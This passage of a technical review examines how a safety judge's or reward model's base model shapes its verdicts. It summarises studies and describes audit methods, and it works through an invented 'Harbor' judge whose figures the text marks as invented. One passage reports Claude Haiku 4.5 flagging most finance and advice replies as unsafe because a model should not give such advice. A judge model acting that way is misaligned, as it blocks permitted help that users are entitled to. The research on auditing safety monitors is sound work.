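To test that, Christian and colleagues trained their own Llama- and Gemma-based reward models with identical data and settings, saving each model every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over about the first 4,000 steps, but it never closed. The rankings settled about a third of the way through the two passes over the data, so the second pass did not bring the models closer together.

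The early changes brought the two models closer together. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model did the reverse, raising its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowering them for "accuracy" and "decision". The preference data evidently moved both models toward a point between where their base models started.

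The runs on a second dataset used 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap. The Qwen-based reward model still had a gap at that point, and it favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. During training on Skywork, the gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not narrow and, if anything, widened.

Two other reward models, which a different team built on Llama and Gemma, still showed a clear gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. But that team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. The result suggests that a large dataset doesn't guarantee that the base model will have little influence, but it doesn't show how much data ordinary training would need to reduce that influence.

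The controlled runs used only small models, and nearly all the tests used one-word answers, though earlier work by the same group found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones. A safety judge might also behave differently from a reward model. "Love" and "freedom" are both harmless answers, so a judge can score them equally without making errors on its labels. The leaning would be more likely to affect messages in which the two values conflict, such as one from an adult asking how to refuse medical treatment their family wants them to have. Christian and colleagues did not test judges on messages like that.

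### Partisan text and hate speech detectors

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, changed a base model's leaning directly and tested classifiers much closer to safety judges. They continued pretraining RoBERTa on each of four collections of American text: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. They first removed text that a hate speech classifier flagged, so that any effect would come mainly from ordinary partisan writing.

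To measure each model's politics, the researchers gave it 62 statements from a political questionnaire and compared the probabilities it assigned to words such as "agree" and "disagree". On a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), training on the left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small.

The team then fine-tuned all four models, and the original RoBERTa, on the same hate speech labels. Overall balanced accuracy hardly differed, at 88.7% for the original and 88.3% to 88.8% for the partisan versions. The table shows the partisan versions' scores on hate speech against particular groups.

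| Text used for further pretraining | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning base models produced better detectors of hatred against minorities, and right-leaning ones produced better detectors of hatred against dominant groups such as men and white people. The first claim has more support, since both left-leaning versions beat both right-leaning ones for Black, Muslim, Latino and LGBTQ+ people. For men, one right-leaning version did best and the other did worst. The differences are at most a few points, and the group scores have no published error ranges.

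A detector can also score lower by flagging more harmless text, so a lower score doesn't mean it was more tolerant of hatred. Among the texts that the left-leaning news version flagged as hateful towards Black people, 82.4% really were hateful, compared with 76.4% for the right-leaning Reddit version. Missed hatred alone can't explain that gap when the overall scores are so close, so the Reddit version must also have flagged more harmless text.

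Partisan pretraining had a larger effect on detecting misinformation. The original RoBERTa had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, the left-leaning versions 88.6% and 87.8%, and the right-leaning ones 86.5% and 86.0%. The left-leaning versions were stricter with false claims from right-leaning outlets and more likely to miss those from left-leaning outlets such as CNN. The right-leaning versions did the opposite. For example, both right-leaning versions accepted a false claim by Donald Trump about rising crime, and both left-leaning versions accepted a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices.

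This experiment is good evidence that the base model can affect a detector, because the labels and settings were the same throughout. It doesn't establish that political opinions caused the effect, because the four collections also differ in topics, vocabulary and style. A model that has read more discussion of racism may simply recognize more coded racist language. The questionnaire scores also predicted the size of the effect poorly. The left-leaning Reddit text shifted RoBERTa's social score by six points, but the resulting detector scored within 1.1 points of the left-leaning news version for every group.

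### Evidence that the fine-tuning data matters more

The bias transfer hypothesis is that a pretrained model's social biases carry over into harmful behavior after fine-tuning. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues tested it with RoBERTa and found that the fine-tuning data usually mattered more.

Researchers trained one classifier to identify people's occupations from online biographies and another to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. For toxicity, they measured the base model's leaning by having it complete sentences about 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", and scoring how negative the completions were. They compared these scores with how often the finished classifier flagged harmless text containing each term as toxic.

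The team then added random noise to the base model's word representations and, separately, tried networks with the same design but no pretraining. These changes greatly altered the base model's leanings but had much less effect on the classifiers' leanings. Without pretraining, the pattern of false alarms across the 50 terms still had a correlation of 0.64 with the original pattern, and the equivalent correlation for occupations was 0.93. An established method for removing gender bias from the base model also left the occupation classifier's bias almost unchanged, although *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that reducing bias in advance often helped.

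Steed and colleagues used regression to compare the two sources of bias. In the toxicity task, a one-standard-deviation increase in the base model's negativity towards a group was associated with a 3.7% increase in false alarms. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of comments about the group that were labelled toxic was associated with a 6.3% increase.

Their figures support a larger role for the base model than this comparison suggests. The 3.7% comes from a regression that includes models whose weights the team had deliberately altered with noise. For the unmodified RoBERTa, which a developer would normally use, the two increases were 5.9% and 6.5%. With the main measure of leaning, the association between the base model's leaning and false alarms hardly changed once the regression accounted for the labels (0.569 before and 0.568 after). It should have weakened if the leaning predicted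 false alarms only because the labels contained the same prejudice. With a second measure, it did weaken and was no longer statistically significant. In the main regression for the unmodified model, the two sources and the other controls explained only about 30% of the variation.

In the most informative test, the researchers removed every labelled training comment that mentioned any of the 50 terms, then trained classifiers with and without pretraining. The table shows how closely each classifier's pattern of false alarms matched that of the ordinary pretrained classifier.

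| | Comments with identity terms kept | Comments with identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the reference) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern largely remained when either source was removed, but not when both were. With the comments removed, only the base model could have supplied the prejudice, and the pretrained classifier labeled the single word "gay" toxic. Steed and colleagues say in their conference slides that the pretrained model "does confer some prejudice".

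Because of this overlap, changing only the base model or cleaning only the labels can appear to have no effect, since the classifier can still learn the leaning from the other source. An auditor who tests one change at a time could wrongly conclude that neither source matters.

The 0.09 should be read with caution, because a network without pretraining has learned nothing about a word that never appears in its training data, so its false alarms on such words are close to random. These networks were also much less accurate than the ordinary classifier (67.4% compared with 94.3%). Neither limitation weakens the evidence from the pretrained classifier, which made nearly the same pattern of errors even though it had seen no labelled examples with these terms.

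### A replication and twelve BERT models

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) report similar results in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. Their team, at the bank Wells Fargo, is different from Steed and colleagues but used the same two tasks, the same measures and nearly the same regression. A conference abstract with the same title, by Gopa, also of Wells Fargo, describes much the same findings, so it shouldn't count as a third study.

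Baksi and colleagues' paper is best treated as a replication with BERT in place of RoBERTa. It makes the results less likely to be peculiar to one base model, but any weakness in the original design would affect both studies. They say in the abstract that slight changes in how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data had a significant effect, but in their experiments, balancing the number of men's and women's biographies changed almost nothing. Removing 75 words closely associated with "he" or "she" did reduce bias in the occupation task. In the toxicity task, removing every mention of the identity terms again helped only when the model had not been pretrained.

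In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024), Ali, Panda and colleagues varied the pretraining text itself. They pretrained BERT at four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million weights, on Wikipedia, on Common Crawl (a large collection of web pages), or on both, for a total of 12 models. Three of the researchers had also worked on the Steed study, so this team is not fully independent either.

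Before fine-tuning, the models pretrained on Common Crawl completed sentences about identity groups more negatively than those pretrained on Wikipedia. The team then fine-tuned all 12 models to detect toxicity. The larger models raised fewer false alarms and treated the groups more evenly, whichever text they had been pretrained on. Little of the clear difference between the base models therefore remained in the classifiers.

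The fine-tuning data probably explains much of this. The team used 89,000 short sentences, made by filling templates with the same 50 identity terms, and trained on three quarters of them. Each term had both toxic and harmless training examples, about 1,300 in total if the terms appeared equally often. The test sentences came from the same collection, so the training labels covered them unusually well.

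Even so, "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" had unusually high false alarm rates whatever the model's size or pretraining text. Ali and colleagues suggest that these terms appeared more often in toxic training sentences, but that would be surprising if every term filled the same templates. Wikipedia and Common Crawl may instead have given all the base models a similar association, which comparing the two sources could not detect. The models also had only 8,000 steps of pretraining, far fewer than a normal BERT, so fine-tuning may have overwritten their leanings more easily.

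### Do the labels control only what they cover?

These results seem less contradictory if the labels determine verdicts on content they cover densely, and the base model determines verdicts on content they leave open. A simple formula makes the idea more precise. Suppose two base models differ in some leaning, and the training set contains n examples that bear on it. Then

share of the gap that remains = k/(n + k)

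where k is the number of relevant examples needed to halve the gap. If k is 100, the whole gap remains with no relevant examples, half remains with 100, and a tenth remains with 900. Only relevant examples count, so a dataset of 77,000 preference pairs could leave a wide gap if few of the pairs say anything about love or freedom.

Some of the evidence fits well. When Steed's team reduced n to zero by removing the identity terms, the pretrained classifier kept almost the same pattern of errors. Most of the difference between pretraining texts disappeared when Ali's team provided over a thousand examples per term. Itzhak and colleagues found that cognitive biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data, which also fits, since that data did not target those biases.

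The reward model results only partly fit the formula. More preference data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, as the formula predicts. But the gap between Qwen and Llama did not narrow during training on Skywork and may have widened, and the formula can't produce a widening gap. The same preference pairs may have affected the base models differently, which would be the kind of interaction a crossed design measures.

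Feng's hate speech results fit less well. The detectors had more than 76,000 training examples and a test set of the same kind, but the partisan versions still differed by a few points on some groups. The effect was larger for the misinformation detectors, which had about 21,000 training examples and where each new claim may depend on facts that no training example covers. This difference between the tasks is in the expected direction, but they differ in too many ways for the comparison to be a good test.

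Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment is harder to explain. Their safety examples included prompts of the same general kind as the test, but the pretraining run still strongly affected which prompts a model refused. One possible explanation is that the examples covered the topics but not the particular wording. To test this, researchers would have to define coverage in advance, for example as the number of training examples that mention a term or closely resemble the input. Otherwise, they could explain any result by saying afterwards that the labels did not cover an input.

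A first check needs no new training. Some of Steed's 50 identity terms are much rarer in the Wikipedia comments than others, and the team published measurements for every term. If the idea is right, the base model's negativity toward a term should predict false alarms better for the rare terms than for the common ones.

A direct test for safety judges could use the drug-mule example. Researchers would measure how strongly several base models associate drug crime with danger, then fine-tune them on a dataset with no examples about drug crime. They would repeat the training with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 drug-crime examples, replacing the same number of unrelated ones to keep the dataset the same size. In a control group, they would swap in the same number of examples about another topic, such as insurance fraud. The gap between judges on messages about drug crime should shrink steadily as the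 drug-crime examples increase and barely change in the control group. If it shrinks just as much in both, new examples of any kind weaken the base model's influence, and coverage is the wrong explanation.

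## Auditing a finished judge without retraining it

Many auditors have the finished judge, the name of its base model and perhaps its weights, but not the training data or the budget to train a new one from a different base model. They therefore can't measure how many verdicts would change with a different base, but they can check whether the judge shares more mistakes with its own base model than with other models.

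### Establishing the ancestry

The model card usually names the base model, but an auditor needs the exact version because pretrained and instruction-tuned versions can behave differently. Published descriptions are sometimes unclear about this. For example, *LLM Guardrails Probing*, a small project on safety classifiers, lists one of its models as the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B but gives the identifier of the pretrained version.

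Auditors who have the weights can check a claim about which base model a judge came from. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a judge's weights should be nearly identical to those of its true base and unrelated to those of other models of the same shape. For Llama Guard 4, only the parts Meta kept from Llama 4 Scout would match.

The auditor should also ask who or what produced the labels. If a Llama model generated them, a judge built on Llama may have acquired the same leanings from both its base model and its labels.

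### Comparing the judge with its untuned base

1. Collect inputs of the kind the judge will face, and have people label them under the judge's policy.
2. Run the judge and its untuned base on every input with the same policy text. If the base doesn't answer in the right format, compare the probabilities it gives to "safe" and "unsafe".
3. Set the base's threshold so that it flags as many inputs as the judge does.
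4. Sort the inputs by which of the three verdicts (judge, base and human label) agree.
5. Read the inputs on which the judge and its base agree with each other but not with the label.

Harbor is an invented judge built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An auditor tests it on 1,000 replies, 300 of which people labeled harmful. Harbor misses 50 harmful replies and wrongly flags 70 harmless ones, for a total of 120 errors. The untuned Llama model makes 200.

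| Which verdicts agree | Replies | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, base and label | 752 | No error to explain |
| Judge and label, but not base | 128 | Fine-tuning may have corrected the base |
| Judge and base, but not label | 72 | The judge may have kept the base's error |
| Base and label, but not judge | 48 | Fine-tuning may have introduced the error |

Llama also misjudges 72 of the 120 replies that Harbor gets wrong, or 60%. If the two models' errors were independent, that number would be 24, or 20%. But some replies are hard for every model, so independence is the wrong comparison.

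A better comparison uses untuned models from other families. Suppose Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, given the same policy and flag rate, also make about 200 errors each. If Qwen shares 58 of Harbor's errors and Mistral shares 56, then Llama's 72 is about 15 more than an unrelated model would share, and only that excess is evidence that the base model matters.

Chance could also produce some of that difference. Suppose Llama and Qwen both share 46 of Harbor's errors, Llama alone shares another 26, and Qwen alone shares another 12. If neither model were closer to Harbor than the other, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 12 would occur about 3% of the time. The control models need to be about as accurate as the base model, because a more accurate model would share fewer errors even if ancestry made no difference.

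### Other explanations for a shared error

Language models often make the same mistakes even when they have different base models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and another kind of automated judge, sold by two vendors, grade work against written criteria. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading of the criteria, unwritten conventions, similar training and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not separate them.

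Those causes also apply to safety judges. If a policy forbids "medical instructions", Harbor and Llama may both flag a reply that repeats the dose printed on a packet, because both apply the rule literally. The human annotators may have assumed an exception the policy doesn't mention. Rerunning both models with a rewritten rule would test this explanation.

Sometimes the label is wrong, so the auditor should have new annotators relabel every example the judge got wrong, mixed with an equal number it got right, without seeing any model's answer. Using a language model instead of these annotators is risky. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to grade other models' answers and found that a grader accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company or family. A Llama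 model that checked Harbor's errors could approve the ones the auditor is looking for.

Without labels, contradictions can still reveal some errors. If a judge answers yes when asked whether a reply is harmful and yes when asked whether the same reply is harmless, one answer must be wrong. But as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, a mistake that models make consistently produces no contradiction. Leanings inherited from the base model could easily be consistent in this way.

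The auditor can get stronger evidence by editing the inputs. If Harbor and Llama both flag a harmless reply about a heart drug, the auditor can replace the drug with a vitamin and leave the rest alone. If both verdicts change and Qwen's stays "safe", the two related models are probably reacting to the same feature. Harbor could still have learned that reaction from its labels.

A low overlap doesn't rule out influence from the base model either, because a base model can affect what its judge learns without giving the same verdicts itself. In the CompanionGuard experiment, two models' verdicts before fine-tuning did not predict how the models would compare afterwards.

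### The frozen-base test

An untuned model may represent harm well but give poor verdicts when asked for them. The frozen-base test avoids this problem by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The auditor runs labeled examples through the base without changing its weights, records the activations at one layer and averages them over each example's tokens. The auditor then trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that works like a judge's new output layer, on these averages. The test requires a copy of the base but not the judge's weights.

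*Beyond Linear Probes* trained such classifiers on prompts from WildGuardMix, using four language models. On the WildGuardMix test set, linear probes had F1 scores of 88.0 with the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, 86.7 with gpt-oss-20b, 85.5 with the pretrained Qwen3 30B and 83.2 with the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B. The two pretrained models did nearly as well as the others, so a model doesn't need instruction tuning to represent much of the distinction in these labels. Llama Guard 3 scored 76.9 on the same test, but Meta had not trained it on WildGuardMix.

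The researchers also tested the Gemma classifiers on three other datasets. The table shows the results for the linear probe, which has only 5,377 adjustable numbers.

| Dataset | Share labeled harmful | Harmful items caught | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 100% | 99.0% | none in the test | not meaningful |
| ToxicChat | about 7% | 78.7% | 12.5% | 32.8% |
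| OpenAI moderation set | about 31% | 85.4% | 32.6% | 54.1% |

The researchers attribute the low precision mainly to differences in what each dataset counts as harmful. On ToxicChat, however, much of the low precision comes from the small share of harmful prompts. If harmful and harmless prompts were equally common and the two error rates stayed the same, precision would be 86%. The researchers' explanation fits the OpenAI set better, because the probe wrongly flagged almost a third of the harmless items there. A more complex classifier, which also used products of activations, reduced false alarms to 8.0% on ToxicChat but left them almost unchanged at 32.0% on the OpenAI set. It flagged requests for bikini pictures and for a love story in which the girl dies, both of which ToxicChat labels harmless.

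A successful probe shows that the base's activations already contain information that separates most harmful text from harmless text. It doesn't show that the base would set the same boundary between the two without labels, because the probe was trained on the labels. The false alarms on the OpenAI set may even show the labels' influence carrying over to unfamiliar text. A successful probe also doesn't show that the finished judge uses the same information, because fine-tuning can change the activations.

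A failed probe is also hard to interpret. In *LLM Guardrails Probing*, probes trained on English data scored about 0.8 macro F1 in English. In Russian, they scored between 0.40 and 0.46 for four untuned models and 0.70 for the model listed as instruction-tuned. Yet with Gemma 2 2B, the area under the precision–recall curve fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. That probe still ranked Russian texts fairly well, but its threshold no longer suited them.

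The test gives stronger evidence about ancestry when the auditor trains probes on several base models with the same labels. For Harbor, the auditor would train one probe on Llama and one on Qwen, then look at the unfamiliar replies where they disagree. If Harbor usually agrees with the Llama probe on these replies, its verdicts follow something particular to Llama's activations. The two probes should have similar accuracy and flag rates. Otherwise, Harbor may agree with the Llama probe only because both are right more often. The labels should come from Harbor's training data if the developer will share it, or from a public dataset with a similar policy.

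### Testing whether judges with the same base agree more

With enough finished judges, an auditor can look for the influence of base models across the whole group. The ancestry test has four steps:

1. Run all the judges on the same inputs and calculate the agreement between every pair, preferably at equal flag rates.
2. Subtract the average agreement of pairs with different bases from the average for pairs with the same base.
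3. Shuffle the base names among the judges and calculate the difference again. Repeat this for every possible arrangement, or for several thousand random ones.
4. Find the share of arrangements with a difference at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value.

The shuffle has to move base-model names among judges, not among pairs, because one unusual judge lowers the agreement in every pair it belongs to, so the pairs are not independent. Small groups can't give a firm result. With three judges on each of two bases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, and with four on each it is about 0.03.

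In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with the same six Llama-based and four Gemma-based reward models as the later study of agency and communion. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how similarly the two models ranked their shared tokens. They then used regression to test whether pairs with the same base model had more similar rankings.

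Pairs with the same base did have more similar rankings. In that later study, Christian and colleagues report that the choice of base accounted for about 27% of the variance in these differences, in a regression with no other factors. A shared developer, a similar number of weights and a similar rank on the RewardBench leaderboard also predicted similarity when each was tested alone.

When the researchers put all four factors into one regression, leaderboard rank accounted for almost all of what the regression explained, and the effect of the base was no longer significant at the 5% level. In a further regression with only rank and base, the coefficient was 0.69 for rank and 0.05 for base. The researchers still conclude that the base has an effect beyond rank. The 27% probably overestimates that effect, because it includes the effect of anything correlated with the base. But controlling for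 rank could remove part of a real effect if a better base model leads to both a higher rank and different preferences.

Size is the hardest factor to separate from the base in these ten models, which form 45 pairs. If all the Llama 3 versions count as one base, 21 pairs share a base, and 13 of those also match in size. None of the 24 pairs with different bases match in size.

Shared developers are less of a problem here. Seven pairs have the same developer, but five of those have different bases, so developers' habits should have made the base effect look smaller. An auditor can control for developers by shuffling base names only among models from the same developer. These ten models allow only 18 such arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.056 and the test can't give a significant result.

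Comparing two models from the same developer can be informative on its own. One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love" and some of its lowest to words about violence. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. These differences can't come from the preference data alone. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this may be because those words appeared mainly in rejected answers in the training examples.

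### How far judges disagree in practice

Classifiers that share a base model can still disagree often. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues ran nine classifiers on three million YouTube comments about American television news. Eight of the nine were BERT-large models that the team had fine-tuned, each on a different dataset. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.27 for comments on CNN videos, 0.25 for Fox News and 0.22 for MSNBC. About 17.5% of the comments were flagged by exactly one classifier, and only 0.03% by all nine. This low agreement suggests that the training data had a large effect, although the team trained only one classifier on each dataset.

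Safety judges split even more sharply when the input is very different from what some of them were built to judge. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on records of AI agents carrying out long tasks. In 400 of the 536 synthetic records, the agent made a dangerous mistake, such as sending private notes to the wrong person, without anyone attacking it. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

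| Judge | Risky records flagged, of 400 | Safe records flagged, of 136 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen 7B | 383 | 126 |
| AgentDoG-Llama 8B | 366 | 117 |
| ShieldAgent | 322 | 101 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 42 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 5 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 1 | 0 |

The two AgentDoG judges use different model families, but their counts imply that they disagreed on only 5% to 15% of the records. The pairs that share a family disagreed far more often, AgentDoG-Llama and Llama Guard 3 on at least 80% of the records and AgentDoG-Qwen and Qwen3Guard on at least 94%. An ancestry test on these judges would find no sign that a shared family increases agreement. But it would be a poor test of the base model's influence, because each judge used its own prompt, and the AgentDoG judges were designed for agents while the other two were designed for conversations.

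Two judges can have high raw agreement and still differ greatly on which replies are harmful. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared WildGuard with a GPT-5.2 model prompted to judge replies. On 1,175 replies to single requests, the two agreed 98.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.65. These figures imply that GPT-5.2 judged about 37 replies fully harmful and WildGuard about 21, and that about 19 replies were in both groups. WildGuard thus missed about half of the replies that GPT-5.2 judged harmful.

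On 290 replies from longer conversations, agreement fell to 62.1% and kappa to 0.28. WildGuard flagged 59% of these replies, while GPT-5.2 rated 35% fully harmful. This difference in strictness accounts for 24 of the 38 points of disagreement, and opposite choices account for the other 14. Part of the difference arises because WildGuard also counts partly harmful replies. When the researchers counted those for GPT-5.2 too, kappa rose to 0.53, but opposite choices still accounted for about 12 points of disagreement.

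Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same instructions for judging replies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. For English replies about violence, crime and similar topics, alpha was 0.60 and raw agreement was 92%. For replies that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people, alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, even though raw agreement was 74%.

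Claude Haiku 4.5 largely explains that result. It called most of the replies in the second group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other models called most of them safe. If five judges pass everything and a sixth flags everything, ten of the 15 pairs always agree, so raw agreement is 67% even though the judges share no view about which replies are worse.

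These six models were prompted, not fine-tuned on harm labels, so their disagreement reflects their earlier training and the vagueness of the word "safe". A base model's tendencies can affect a judge more in categories where models disagree this way, so an auditor with little time should test those first.

### Why related judges should not count as separate votes

An auditor may want to settle doubtful cases by a majority vote among several judges. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes.

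*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a related task, in which language models had to read records of a coding agent's work and name the step where it first went wrong. Two GPT-6 models named the same step, or both found no mistake, in 52 of 57 records. The next most similar pair, GPT-5.5 and o3, agreed in 21. Three models, one from each of these generations, all agreed in only three records. All the models come from OpenAI, so coming from the same company did not produce much agreement between generations.

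Agreement between the GPT-6 models did not mean they were right. The researchers restarted the agent many times from the steps before and after each mistake the models named, and measured how often it succeeded. For each GPT-6 model, 30 of the 46 steps it named had no measurable effect on the agent's chance of success. On a panel of three, the two GPT-6 models would have formed a majority in at least 52 records, whatever the third model answered.

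A standard formula shows how much correlation weakens a panel. If every pair among n equally accurate judges has an error correlation of ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.3 they are worth about 2.3.

Choosing judges from different providers may not lower the correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider. The auditor should measure the correlation on labeled inputs and give less weight to judges whose errors overlap. A base effect can also be hard to see in the ancestry test when nearly all judges make similar mistakes.

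### An audit record

This record continues the invented example of Harbor. All its figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Harbor 8B, version 1.2; writes "safe" or "unsafe" |
| Base model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; weights compared and confirmed |
| Training labels | 40,000 replies; the developer says people labeled three quarters and Llama 3.3 70B the rest |
| Policy | Harbor's own 11 categories, with identical text for every model |
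| Test inputs | 1,000 replies from a health advice service; 300 labeled harmful by a majority of three people (kappa 0.58) |
| Repeat run | 2 of 1,000 verdicts changed |
| Errors | 50 harmful replies missed, 70 harmless ones flagged |
| Errors shared with untuned models | Llama 72, Qwen 58, Mistral 56, at equal flag rates |
| Relabeling | New annotators reversed 22 of the 120 labels; of the 98 errors left, Llama shares 57 and Qwen 44 |
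| Pattern | 24 of those 57 are harmless replies about medicine doses; Qwen flags only 9 of the 24 |
| Edited inputs | Replacing the medicine with a vitamin changed Harbor's verdict on 17 of the 24 and Llama's on 19 |
| Frozen-base test | Llama and Qwen probes, trained on the same public labels and similarly accurate, disagreed on 140 replies; Harbor matched the Llama probe on 88 |
| Ancestry test | Eight judges, four on each of two bases; agreement 84% with the same base and 81% with different bases; p = 0.17 |
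| Finding | Llama probably contributes to false alarms about medicine doses; no clear evidence of its influence on other topics |
| Confidence | Moderate for medicine doses, low elsewhere |
| Still unknown | Whether the leaning came from Llama's pretraining, its instruction tuning or the labels written by Llama 3.3 70B |
| What would change the finding | A Qwen-based judge trained on Harbor's labels that wrongly flags the same 24 replies |

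## Deciding whether to reduce the base model's influence, and how

An audit may find that the base model affects a judge's verdicts, but that alone is no reason to change anything. When the labels don't determine a verdict, something else must, and what a large model learned in pretraining is often a better guide than chance.

### The case for leaving it alone

Untuned models can already recognize a lot of harm. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose chat models with dedicated judges on five sets of prompts. On WildGuardMix's own test, WildGuard had an F1 of 0.888 and Gemma 3 12B had 0.853. On the other four, Gemma averaged 0.790 and WildGuard 0.783, although WildGuard was trained on about 87,000 examples and Gemma had no training as a judge.

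The comparison favors Gemma somewhat, because it is larger and the researchers used the best of several prompts for it. Some of its skill also comes from Google's instruction tuning. Even so, a developer who weakened the base model's influence on all judgments could lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

The labels can also be wrong. Ferrao's team had six students relabel 1,275 WildGuardMix prompts. The new labels matched the originals on 72.5% of the prompts, while 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

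The researchers chose hard cases, so these figures don't mean that over a quarter of WildGuardMix is wrong. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the training data, then picked prompts from the rest that the classifiers gave an average harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. In the 500-item check by Rao and colleagues, which did not single out hard cases, GPT-4's prompt labels matched the human majority 92% of the time.

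Changes from safe to harmful occurred in 18.7% of adversarial prompts and 7.0% of the others. These must be percentages of all prompts in each group, although the paper's wording suggests percentages of the originally safe prompts. Adversarial prompts were 70.1% of the total, and 0.701 × 18.7% + 0.299 × 7.0% = 15.2%, which matches the overall rate.

The new labels are uncertain too. The students agreed with one another on about 78% of prompts, assuming they called roughly half of them harmful (kappa 0.55). They therefore disagreed with the original labels only slightly more often than with each other. Training on the new labels instead of the old ones raised average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. That gain is about as large as the variation the team saw across ten runs of another of its training methods, so it is weak evidence that the new labels are better.

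A check of randomly chosen labels can miss this problem. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that two people reviewed 128 items from a new safety dataset and agreed with 128 and 127 of the labels. They also checked whether an explanation fitted each label, so they probably saw an argument for it. Even a careful random check is weak evidence about borderline cases, where the base model is most likely to matter and may be right when the label is wrong.

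### A test for useful influence

To find out whether the base model's influence is useful, an auditor can get fresh human labels for the inputs on which judges with different base models disagree:

1. Train judges on two base models with the same labels, as in a base swap, and collect the inputs on which they disagree whatever the seed.
2. Have three people label each of these inputs under the written policy, without seeing any verdict or earlier label.
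3. Count how often each judge matches the majority, topic by topic.
4. Do the same for a sample of inputs on which the judges agree, since both may be wrong.

If neither base model were better, each judge would match the new label on about half of the disputed inputs. With 200 disputed inputs, a split more uneven than 114 to 86 would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

Suppose the developer of Harbor, the invented Llama-based judge, trains a Qwen-based version on the same labels, and the two disagree on 300 replies.

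| Topic | Disputed replies | Llama version right | Qwen version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine doses | 80 | 22 | 58 |
| Slang for drugs | 70 | 52 | 18 |
| Everything else | 150 | 78 | 72 |

Llama's influence makes the classifier's verdicts worse on medicine doses and better on slang. On everything else, it changes verdicts without making them clearly better or worse. Replacing Llama with Qwen would fix the problem with doses but lose the knowledge of slang, so the developer needs a remedy aimed at medicine doses.

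Errors in the new labels make the two judges look closer in accuracy than they are. If every input has a right answer and annotators err independently, a kappa of 0.55 implies that each annotator is right about 87% of the time, and a majority of three about 95%. A judge that is right on 70% of disputed inputs would appear right on 65% with one annotator and 68% with three.

Ferrao's annotators took a median of 57 seconds per prompt, including the time to write a sentence about the user's intent. At that speed, three labels for each of the 300 replies would take about 14 hours. If the annotators often split two to one on a topic, the policy is probably unclear there, and the developer should rewrite it before training.

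### More labels

If the influence is unwanted on many topics, the obvious remedy is to train on more labels. About 100,000 preference pairs removed most of the gap between Christian's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models.

A smaller experiment shows how the number of labels affects a judge's stability. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They drew four random subsets of WildGuardMix at each of four training-set sizes and trained a judge on each subset.

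| Training examples | Average F1 | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
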